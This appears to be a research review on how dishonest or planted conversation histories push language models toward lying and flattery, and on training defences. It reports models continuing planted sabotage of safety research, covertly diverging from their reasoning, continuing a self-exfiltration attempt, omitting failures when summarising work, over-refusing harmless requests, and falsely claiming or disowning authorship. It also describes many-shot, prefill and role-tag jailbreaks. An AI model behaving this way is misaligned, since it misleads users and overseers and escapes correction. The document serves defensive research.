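The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate when dishonest histories are rare. If the classifier in the first row caught only half of the dishonest histories but had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about a third of its flags would be correct.

Which row of the table applies depends on the kind of history. People probably plant long dishonest histories in only a tiny fraction of conversations. Flattery that builds up during a conversation is likely more common, given that current models readily gave in to persistent users in Tang and colleagues' tests. If so, a classifier for flattery would raise fewer false alarms for each correct one, but it would flag so many conversations that refusing to continue them would be impractical.

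Checking every turn makes a false alarm more likely. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, independently, it will raise at least one in 63% of honest conversations of 100 turns. In practice the false alarms would cluster in certain conversations, so the figure would be lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a related problem when they used probes to monitor software agents. On the longer tasks, a general question about unrequested actions produced false positives, so they had to ask specifically about hidden side tasks.

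They compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step but set each threshold using the test data, so the rate in real use could be higher. They also acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong. If both labels are wrong equally often, even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.74%, because some of the transcripts labeled honest contain lies. An experimenter would have to check the flagged transcripts by hand to verify a rate of 0.01% with this data.

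A second classifier can help by checking only the flagged conversations. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about half of the conversations that both flagged would really have a dishonest history. But the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, especially on conversations that contain lies for a good reason.

### Legitimate conversations that contain lies

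Many conversations look dishonest even though nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A novelist may ask a model to speak as a con artist for forty turns. A compliance officer may paste in a chatbot's conversations with customers and ask which statements were false. A teacher may ask for plausible wrong answers for a quiz. Researchers who build datasets like FIBS need thousands of deliberate lies.

Role-play is hard to label, even for careful experimenters. Hopkins and colleagues included scenarios such as a media representative who blames a product recall on packaging when the real concern is contamination, but they treat these labels as uncertain because the model may only be playing a character. Their review with GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels in the whole dataset.

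A classifier would need to see the instructions that set up the fiction, but a developer may have deleted them, as in the role-play example where the con-artist turns stay in the history after the game ends. These turns are harmless during the game but become harmful once a customer asks a sincere question, so the classifier has to consider the user's current question as well as whether the earlier turns contain lies.

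The best response to a flag also depends on the conversation. Refusing would stop the novelist and the compliance officer from working. Deleting the suspicious turns would be worse for the compliance officer, because those turns are the material under review. Inserting trusted records before the model replies would help the compliance officer and the car buyer, and would do little more than add some irrelevant text to the novelist's conversation. A developer could therefore tolerate far more false alarms from a classifier that only triggers a lookup than from one that blocks the conversation.

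## Do models resist a planted history because they notice it was planted?

In most of the experiments so far, the model did not write the bad turns in its history. A trained model that stays honest after such a history may have learned to stop lying. Or it may have learned to ignore assistant turns that don't look like its own, in which case it would still build on its own lies in a long session.

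Current models sometimes recognise planted turns, especially when asked, but they often return to their usual answer without doing so. Most of this evidence concerns everyday preferences and harmful actions by software agents. Only one of the tests below measures honesty towards the user, by examining how models summarise flawed work.

### Detection and resistance

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, from a team largely at the UK AI Security Institute, measures detection and resistance after planting text in a model's turns. Detection means the model, when asked, correctly answers that someone inserted some of its earlier text. Resistance means the model abandons the planted position and moves back towards its usual one, whether or not it mentions the planted text.

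The main experiment used about 1,500 harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, because a model that refuses to carry on from "I want to take over the world" may be refusing the content without detecting that the line was planted. Each model answered every question in seven wordings, and the experiment kept only the questions that the model answered the same way all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

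They then planted text that argued for the other option. It was either the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its reply, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. The first two were cut off mid-sentence. Only the complete reply resembles a dishonest history. In one example, Opus 4.5 normally preferred indie games to blockbusters, and it still chose indie games after a planted reply in favour of blockbusters.

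The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the planted text opposed its preference.

| Planted text | Detected | Resisted but not detected | Detected but not resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Opening words of the reply | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the opposing text and never flagged text it had written itself. In 32–40% of trials (the sum of the last two columns), it either detected the planted text or resisted it, but not both. For the complete reply, subtraction gives about 5% of trials in which it did both. The model therefore resisted in about a third of trials, and in roughly 85% of those it then claimed the planted reply as its own. Across all eight models, three kinds of planting and both directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

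These rates understate what Opus 4.5 can detect, because it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, or had a description of how such tampering works, its balanced accuracy on complete replies (the average of its success rates on planted and genuine text) rose from near chance, which is 50%, to 69–72%. Detection fell when the question didn't mention tampering. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives an even stronger hint in its prefill-detection experiments, where the system prompt told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response.

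The explanations Opus 4.5 gave when it could reason also make the headline rates harder to interpret. When it detected planted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, chiefly the visible "thinking" tag. Opus 4.5 rarely writes that tag in reply to a casual question, and the researchers used it because closed models don't accept text planted in their hidden reasoning. When it detected planted complete replies, it cited a mismatch in voice 69% of the time and a contradiction 50% of the time, typically between the planted reply and its own final answer. Where it cited a contradiction, the model may have resisted first and become suspicious only when it looked back.

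### Style affects detection, and preference affects resistance

To separate the cues, the researchers compared planted text that argued for the model's preferred option with planted text that argued against it. They also had other models reword the text without changing its arguments. The table shows the effect of each change as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplied the odds of the outcome. An odds ratio of 4.7, for example, turns a 10% chance into about 34%.

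| Model | Foreign wording: detection | Opposing position: detection | Opposing position: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

Foreign wording made the Claude models much more suspicious, but its pooled effect on resistance was close to zero. An opposing position greatly increased resistance in all eight models. Style drove detection only in the Claude models. Wording made no difference to detection in Gemini 3 Flash, and the other four models detected almost nothing. DeepSeek V3 claimed every planted text that the researchers had rewritten in pirate dialect as its own.

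By contrast, disguising the planted text lowered both detection and resistance. When the writer of the text first saw five of the target model's genuine replies, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Resistance fell less. The model also resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, but its detection rate was about the same.

This experiment planted preferences about things like garden lawns, and nobody has repeated it with false statements. If lies work like preferences, a model would resist a planted falsehood mainly because it firmly believes the truth, and would give way more easily where it is unsure.

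### Planted misconduct

The team also tried 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. When they planted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. The model almost never attributed the text to someone else. It tended to blame a leading question or treat the planted answer as its own mistake, and in one case wrote that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree". This is fairly strong evidence that a model can resist a planted history without noticing that it was planted.

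The results looked different in a misalignment-continuation test, which starts a model partway through a task where "it" has already misbehaved. The researchers used 500 invented transcripts of AI agents doing things such as sabotaging research or copying data without permission. They cut each transcript shortly before a further act of misconduct and had the model write the next message. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, and Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, in about 58%.

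Models stopped misbehaving much more often than they acknowledged having misbehaved. Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%. For a dishonest history, acknowledgement matters more, because a model that only stops lying leaves the earlier falsehood uncorrected.

When the researchers then asked who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. "Not me" was the correct answer for every transcript, but the test has no control. A control would need transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had misbehaved this badly, and these are hard to obtain. Without them, the result doesn't show whether the model recognised foreign text or would deny writing any misconduct, including its own. The 0% false-alarm rate from the preference questions doesn't settle this, because those questions involved no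 misconduct to deny.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts a 2025 Anthropic finding that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. This suggests that a model may be more likely to continue bad behavior in its history if it believes it wrote that history.

### Hidden tags and failed work

Models can also answer the authorship question correctly for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. The researchers found one such reason in their own software, which appended hidden tags of scrambled text to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags appeared in the raw request to the model but not in the transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave them as its reason for denying that it wrote a message. On one set of chat logs, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without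 them. On coding transcripts, the tags made a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

Success also misled some models about which work was theirs. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a software fix as their own if it had worked. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

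A model doesn't become more honest by disowning what it wrote. If a dealer's chatbot gives a buyer a false mileage and later insists that it never did, it has told the buyer a second falsehood. Training that rewards a model for distancing itself from bad turns could encourage such denials, because the model wrote none of the bad turns in the training data.

Models rarely mention planted text unless asked about it. The researchers took 198 ordinary conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80 when asked to rate how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. But when 14 models only had to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of replies from any of them mentioned tampering. A system prompt that warned Opus 4.5 about planted text raised its resistance on the preference questions by 17 to 45 percentage points,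 but it also made the model abandon genuine earlier answers in 12% of cases instead of 1%.

### Continuation tests in system cards

Kirk, Souly and colleagues later built a similar test for their 2026 study *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Anthropic has published results of the same kind in a system card, a document that a developer releases with a new model. Anthropic had outside testers place Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) in transcripts where an AI agent had already begun, in small ways, to compromise safety research. The testers measured how often each model actively continued:

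| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |

When a model continued, the testers also checked whether its private reasoning matched what it wrote or did. They found a mismatch in 65% of these cases for Mythos Preview, 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Such a mismatch suggests covert behaviour, so the mismatch rate is a closer measure of dishonesty than the continuation rate.

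Noticing the artificial set-up doesn't explain the ranking. The testers reproduced real tasks with the software that had generated the transcripts, then asked the models to distinguish the copies from real use. Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 74% and Sonnet 4.6 68%. Mythos Preview was better than Sonnet 4.6 at spotting the artificial material, yet it continued the sabotage more often. This is weak evidence, since only three models were tested, and the testers did not ask the models who had written the earlier turns.

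The card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later 2026 model, includes a test that does measure honesty. Anthropic filled the history with partly failed coding work, such as code that failed some tests, and asked the model to summarise what it had done. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold improvement, although the figures differ by a factor of more than seven. It acknowledges that the models had not written the planted work and that the transcripts were shorter than many where the problem occurs in practice.

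That concession could matter a great deal. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge actions that appear to be their own more favourably than identical actions from elsewhere. A model that suspects the failed code is someone else's might therefore report its faults more readily. Anthropic believes the improvement is genuine, which is plausible given its size, but asking the model to summarise its own failed work would be a better test.

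### How noticing could flatten a curve

The same doubt applies to the NLL curves. Suppose that the bad answer is a single word, such as a false "no", and that the untrained model's curve is C n^(−α). Suppose also that training has no effect except that, with probability d, the model treats a planted history as someone else's and is then certain to answer honestly. The rest of the time it behaves as before. The probability of the lie is then (1 − d) times its old value. Taking minus the logarithm gives

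NLL = C n^(−α) − log(1 − d)

The new term doesn't depend on n, so it is indistinguishable from a higher offset K. At d = 0.95 it is about 3. If d rises with length, because a longer history contains more foreign text to notice, the curve can become flat. The table uses invented numbers with C = 8 and α = 0.5, and assumes the model never mistakes its own turns for someone else's.

| Shots | d | NLL, planted history | Chance of a lie, planted history | NLL, own history | Chance of a lie, own history |
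|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 2.0 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 0.7% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.99 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 61% |

An experimenter who tested only planted histories would conclude that the model resists at any length, but the model would be as vulnerable as before training in a conversation where it had told the lies itself.

It is unknown whether this happened in Ackerman and Panickssery's work. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUROC of 0.505 on the replaced-turn test, so the model probably couldn't spot foreign turns before training. Fine-tuning could have taught it to, because bad turns always came from outside and a recovery turn always followed them. That would have been the right lesson for the histories they pasted into a user message, because pasted dialogue is not the model's own conversation. Spotting foreign turns is also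 harder in the replaced-turn test, where only one turn is foreign, than in a many-shot history, where every turn is.

A model can also be less honest about a history it did not write. The model that Li and colleagues trained to confess disclosed less about transcripts written by the untrained GPT-4.1 than about its own. Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training the student on bad turns it wrote itself, but their studies measured accuracy and task success, not lying.

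### A control that uses the model's own lies

An experimenter can test whether this explains the resistance by comparing how a model behaves after planted lies and after lies it actually told. Anthropic made a partly similar comparison for Mythos Preview's system card, using destructive actions instead of lies. It collected real coding sessions in which either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had each model continue both models' sessions. Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets, but the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions were used.

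For dishonesty, the experimenter would first need genuine lies from the model. The MASK method can supply them, if the experimenter then deletes the prompt that pressured the model to lie. These turns are in the model's own words, but it would not have written them without the prompt. A persistent simulated user, as in the tests by Tang and colleagues, would draw more natural lies from the model, although it is harder to get the same number of lies in every conversation.

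The next step is to build histories that contain the same falsehoods about the same questions but differ in who worded them:

| History | Wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own lies | The model's | Behaviour in a real long session |
| The same lies, reworded | Another model's | Whether style alone changes the result |
| The same lies, reworded in imitation | Another model's, copying the tested model's style | Whether rewording itself has an effect |
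| Honest answers to the same questions | The model's | How often the model disowns good turns |

The experimenter would use the same questions throughout, because a model lies more readily about some subjects than others. They would also match the lengths and check the raw requests for stray tags.

At each history length, the experimenter measures the NLL of the same false answer to a new question, before and after training, and fits C, α and K separately for each history. If the curve flattens after reworded lies but not after the model's own, the training has taught the model to discount foreign text. If it flattens equally after both, authorship doesn't explain the flattening. The experimenter should ask the model who wrote the turns only in a separate copy of the conversation, since asking makes models more suspicious. The model's answer can't replace the comparison of curves, because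 models often resist without noticing that the history was planted.

Once training has made a model honest, it will produce few lies of its own, and lies collected before training may no longer match its style. The experimenter could collect a second set by instructing the trained model to lie and then deleting the instruction. Including the model's own lies in the training data, with the bad turns masked, would also make authorship a less useful cue, though in experiments by Chaurasia and colleagues, a model's own mistakes transferred less far than supplied lies.

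## Do the gains transfer to unseen kinds of dishonest history?

Developers cannot train a model on every dishonest history it will meet, so the benefits of training have to carry over to kinds it has not seen. In several experiments, training against one problem also reduced a related one, though usually by less, and it sometimes made a third problem worse. These experiments mostly measured harmful answers and agreement with a user's wrong suggestion. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on one kind of long dishonest history protects a model against another.

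A dishonest history can differ from those in training in its form of dishonesty, length, format, topic or author. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which a car dealer's chatbot lies for thirty turns. The form is new if the assistant flatters a student instead, and the length is new if the lies go on for 300 turns. The format is new if a user pastes the whole conversation into one message. The topic is new if the lies are about damp in a flat. The author is new if the model told the lies itself and someone else wrote those in training.

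### How a bad pattern spreads to other topics and formats

Anil and colleagues tested whether harmful examples on one topic lead to harmful answers on another. The final question always asked for help deceiving people. When all the examples came from the discrimination category, the attack failed. When they came from every category except deception, it worked as well as with deception examples. The other categories mostly showed the same pattern, although diverse examples from outside a category were often somewhat less effective than examples from within it. The separate group that reran the attack on HarmBench also found that the diversity of the examples mattered.

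Narrow examples may therefore be poor training data as well. If fifty lies about cars do not make a model more likely to flatter a student, then training it to give frank feedback on an essay after those lies teaches it little, because it would have been frank anyway. The model may learn to resist lies about cars but still be susceptible to other dishonest patterns. This is an inference, since the experiment varied the attack and not the training. Tests have the same problem, because a model that stays honest about the essay after fifty lies about cars may not have been pushed toward flattery at all. A fair test needs a history of flattery or a mixed one.

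The attack transfers more easily to new formats. Changing the role tags shifted the intercept of the insult curve but not its slope, and seemed to make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest that safety training had covered only conversations with the standard tags.

They also looked at how the model handles unfamiliar tags. They computed the average difference between the activations at user tags and at assistant tags in 1,000 ordinary conversations, then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to align with those of the correct role. A model can evidently learn a new conversation format within a few turns, so training that covers only one format may be easy to get around. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* used random fake labels to try to prevent this.

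### Is the content or the length to blame?

Training on dishonest turns is based on the assumption that those turns cause the problem. Kim and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for harmful answers. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with various kinds of material, then asked one of 50 harmful questions that models had refused in a fresh prompt. In most experiments, the prompt opened with a malicious instruction called "Secret Role". They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

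To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of shots, the study used examples of three sizes, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 of them filled 128,000 tokens. The success rate depended mainly on the length in tokens and surprisingly little on the content. On the Llama models, prompts filled with harmless questions and answers led to more harmful replies at every length than prompts filled with harmful ones. Meaningless placeholder text and a single harmless exchange repeated throughout the prompt both worked about as well as harmful examples or better. The study does not give the share of the effect that came from length, but the harmful content seems to have added nothing on these models.

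The success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near 128,000 tokens. When continuous prose filled the prompt, the first peak came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A developer who tested only the middle lengths would therefore have underestimated the risk. A power law of the form C n^(−α) + K cannot fit this curve because it either only rises or only falls.

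When the opening instruction was harmless, the models largely resisted, and the success rate rose mainly near the maximum length. The early peak was therefore probably due in large part to the malicious instruction, and these results don't show that length alone breaks a model's safety training.

Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for diverse topics, which contradicts the 2024 result. They suggest the results may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, which models may already have learned to resist, whereas Anil and colleagues had an unaligned model write new ones.

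A comparison with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B supports this idea. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples made the model more likely to give a harmful answer, and harmless ones did not. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to long harmless prompts. Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Perhaps the model learned to resist long runs of harmful answers without becoming safer in long conversations generally. But instruction tuning changes many things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that defence.

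If length also weakens honesty, developers will need to train on long honest histories as well as dishonest ones. Length may matter less for lying than for refusals, because a model can stop refusing without any example to copy, but it can repeat a false mileage only if one appeared earlier. In Shnaidman's much shorter conversations, neutral dialogue also hardly affected the model's answers. An experimenter could test the effect of length by comparing a model's honesty after a long dishonest history and after an honest one of the same length.

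### Training a model to ignore misleading cues

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question in the same way with and without a misleading cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind. The older one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The developer asks the model a plain question and saves its answer.
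2. The developer adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user prefers a wrong option.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give the saved answer to the question with the cue.

For a saved answer y, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

loss = − sum over the versions with a cue of log P(y | version)

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares activations instead of answers. It penalises the squared difference between the activations for the two prompts, but only at the tokens after the cue.

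For a dishonest history, the plain question would be the buyer's question about the airbags, asked in a fresh conversation, and the cue would be the forty turns of lies that originally came before it. The method can only teach the model to behave as well as it already does in the fresh conversation, so a model that flatters students even there would learn to flatter them more consistently. To avoid a similar problem, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused without a jailbreak. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites evidence that the method can worsen existing misbehaviour.

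BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT was much stronger against jailbreaks. It cut the jailbreak success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. Across two sets, the average success rate was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model. The jailbreak tests mixed wrappers from the training data with new ones, so they partly measured transfer to new formats. Irpan and colleagues trained and tested for sycophancy and jailbreaks separately, so we can't tell from these results whether training on one helped with the other.

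### Do the gains cross from one problem to another?

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested transfer on Gemma-3-27B, Google's open model. They trained it on one problem at a time and measured its behavior on four. The frustration test measures signs of distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. The prefill test measures how much more often the model complies with a harmful request when someone else has written the opening words of its reply.

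| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the untrained model | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) | Added compliance from a prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Jailbreak training more than halved sycophancy, even though it included no sycophancy examples. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both problems require the model to resist a confident but misleading context. But the same training didn't reduce jailbreak success in this test (0.49 to 0.51), so a general resistance to jailbreaks can't explain the drop in sycophancy. Sycophancy training had almost no effect on jailbreaks either (0.49 to 0.47), although the paper's summary of contributions lists this as an improvement.

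Frustration training made the model much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. They conclude that training transfers when two problems need the same correction and can backfire when they need opposite ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but the table covers only one model.

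By that reasoning, lying, flattery and fabrication should be good candidates for transfer, because in all three the model should say what it believes. But they call for very different replies. The car dealer's chatbot has to look up a figure, the student's assistant has to give an unwelcome opinion, and the lawyer's assistant has to retract its own citations.

Another of their experiments is closer to a long history, with up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a person in the prompt. These facts can lead a model to speak as that person and adopt their views. Training on facts about Hitler stopped the model from adopting the identities of 43 other figures, and BCT did so without harming its behaviour with benign figures. But none of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

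### When the cue changes or turns out to be right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, examined such failures more closely. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four consistency methods to ignore one kind of cue, a suggested answer placed before a multiple-choice question. They then tested the models on five other kinds of cue, including a planted earlier answer and a set of examples with wrong answers. Both of these resemble a short dishonest history.

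All four methods reduced how often the models followed the trained cue, but the gains on the other five kinds were smaller on average. BCT lowered Llama's rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The best method uses RL to make the model choose the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it. This training led Gemma to answer "D" to 54% of questions without a cue, which made it look resistant to cues for other letters.

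Gupta and colleagues found that the position of the cue also mattered, even among cues that were about equally persuasive before training. On Llama, ACT removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the answer options but only 17% for cues placed after them. Training BCT with cues in several positions extended its protection to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

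The models also became less likely to follow correct suggestions. On questions that a model got wrong without help, a cue naming the right answer lost about as much influence as one naming a wrong answer. This is a serious drawback for long conversations, because most of what an assistant said earlier is usually true. A model trained to discount its earlier turns might resist a false mileage but also disregard the correct service date it gave two turns earlier.

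Gupta and colleagues then took a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer and reset them to their activations from the prompt without the cue. This corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training seems to have weakened this mechanism without removing it, which may explain why cues in a new position still worked. The models were small and answered with a single letter, so the results could differ in free-form conversations.

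### Which kinds of transfer have researchers tested?

The table covers methods that train a model on conversation histories or misleading cues. "Tested" means researchers deliberately tried cases outside the training data in that respect, whether or not the model passed. "Partly" means the cases were only somewhat new, or several things changed at once. Where a row has two methods, the marks describe the better-tested one.

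| Training method | What the tests measured | Form | Length | Format | Topic | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL on up to 10 shots | Harmful answers | Untested | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| SFT on up to 65 shots | Harmful answers, insults | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Admitting lies and hidden goals | Tested | Partly | Untested | Tested | Partly |
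| SFT on honest replies only | Lying, censored facts | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| MAIGO and PivotOPD | Task success | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Pressure-Tune and truth-serum reward | Sycophancy | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Consistency training | Sycophancy, harmful answers, personas | Tested | Untested | Tested | Tested | Untested |

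Only the 2024 training on up to 10 shots was clearly tested on longer histories, and the slope did not flatten there. The fine-tuning on up to 65 shots still worked on two new collections of harmful questions, but it was not tested on histories longer than those in training. Self-report fine-tuning generalized to very different kinds of deception, but each conversation the model was trained on contained only one lie. No method has been fully compared on planted lies and the model's own lies, which would show whether the model had merely learned to discount text it did not write.

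### A test that leaves out one form of dishonesty

An experimenter could test transfer between forms by training on two of lying, flattery and fabrication and testing on the third. The dishonest answer to each final question should be a single word, so that differences in wording don't distort the NLL. The question might ask whether a car has been in an accident, whether an essay is ready to publish, or whether a cited case exists. The experimenter would first ask each question neutrally in a fresh conversation and keep those where the model gives the honest answer.

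Each training conversation would contain 1 to 64 dishonest shots, which would be masked, followed by an honest reply. The experimenter would train three models, each on a different pair of the three forms of dishonest history, and a fourth on all three. A fifth would train on honest conversations of the same lengths, to show how much of any gain comes from fine-tuning or practice with long prompts.

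The experimenter would then test all five models and the untrained model on every form at 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 512 shots, measure the NLL of the dishonest answer at each length, and fit C, α and K separately for each model and form. The power law is undefined at 0 shots, so that result needs its own column. The longest histories help distinguish a flatter slope from a higher floor.

The fits have to be separate because a higher intercept and a flatter slope can give the same NLL at a single length. Suppose the untrained model has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 on the held-out form. Either doubling C or halving α raises the NLL at 16 shots from 2 to 4. At 256 shots, the model with the higher intercept gives the dishonest answer 37% of the time, and the one with the flatter slope gives it 14% of the time.

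To measure how much of the flattening transfers, the experimenter could compare the models' slopes on the unseen form:

share transferred = (α untrained − α trained without the form) / (α untrained − α trained on all three)

If the slope is 0.5 in the untrained model, 0.1 after training on all three forms and 0.4 after training without flattery, then a quarter of the gain transfers to flattery, since (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25. This fraction is meaningless if training on all three forms doesn't flatten the slope, because the denominator is then close to zero.

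To avoid misleading results, the experimenter should also check that the model still uses what it said earlier when the history is honest, since it may have learned to ignore its own turns. They should also repeat the neutral questions with the dishonest history in place, to find out whether the model still believes the honest answer.

Flattery is probably the most useful form of dishonesty to leave out of training first. Developers can check mileage against repair records and citations against a legal database, but they have no such reference for the quality of an essay. If training on lies and fabrications also flattened the slope for flattery, developers could avoid much of the work of judging essay quality.
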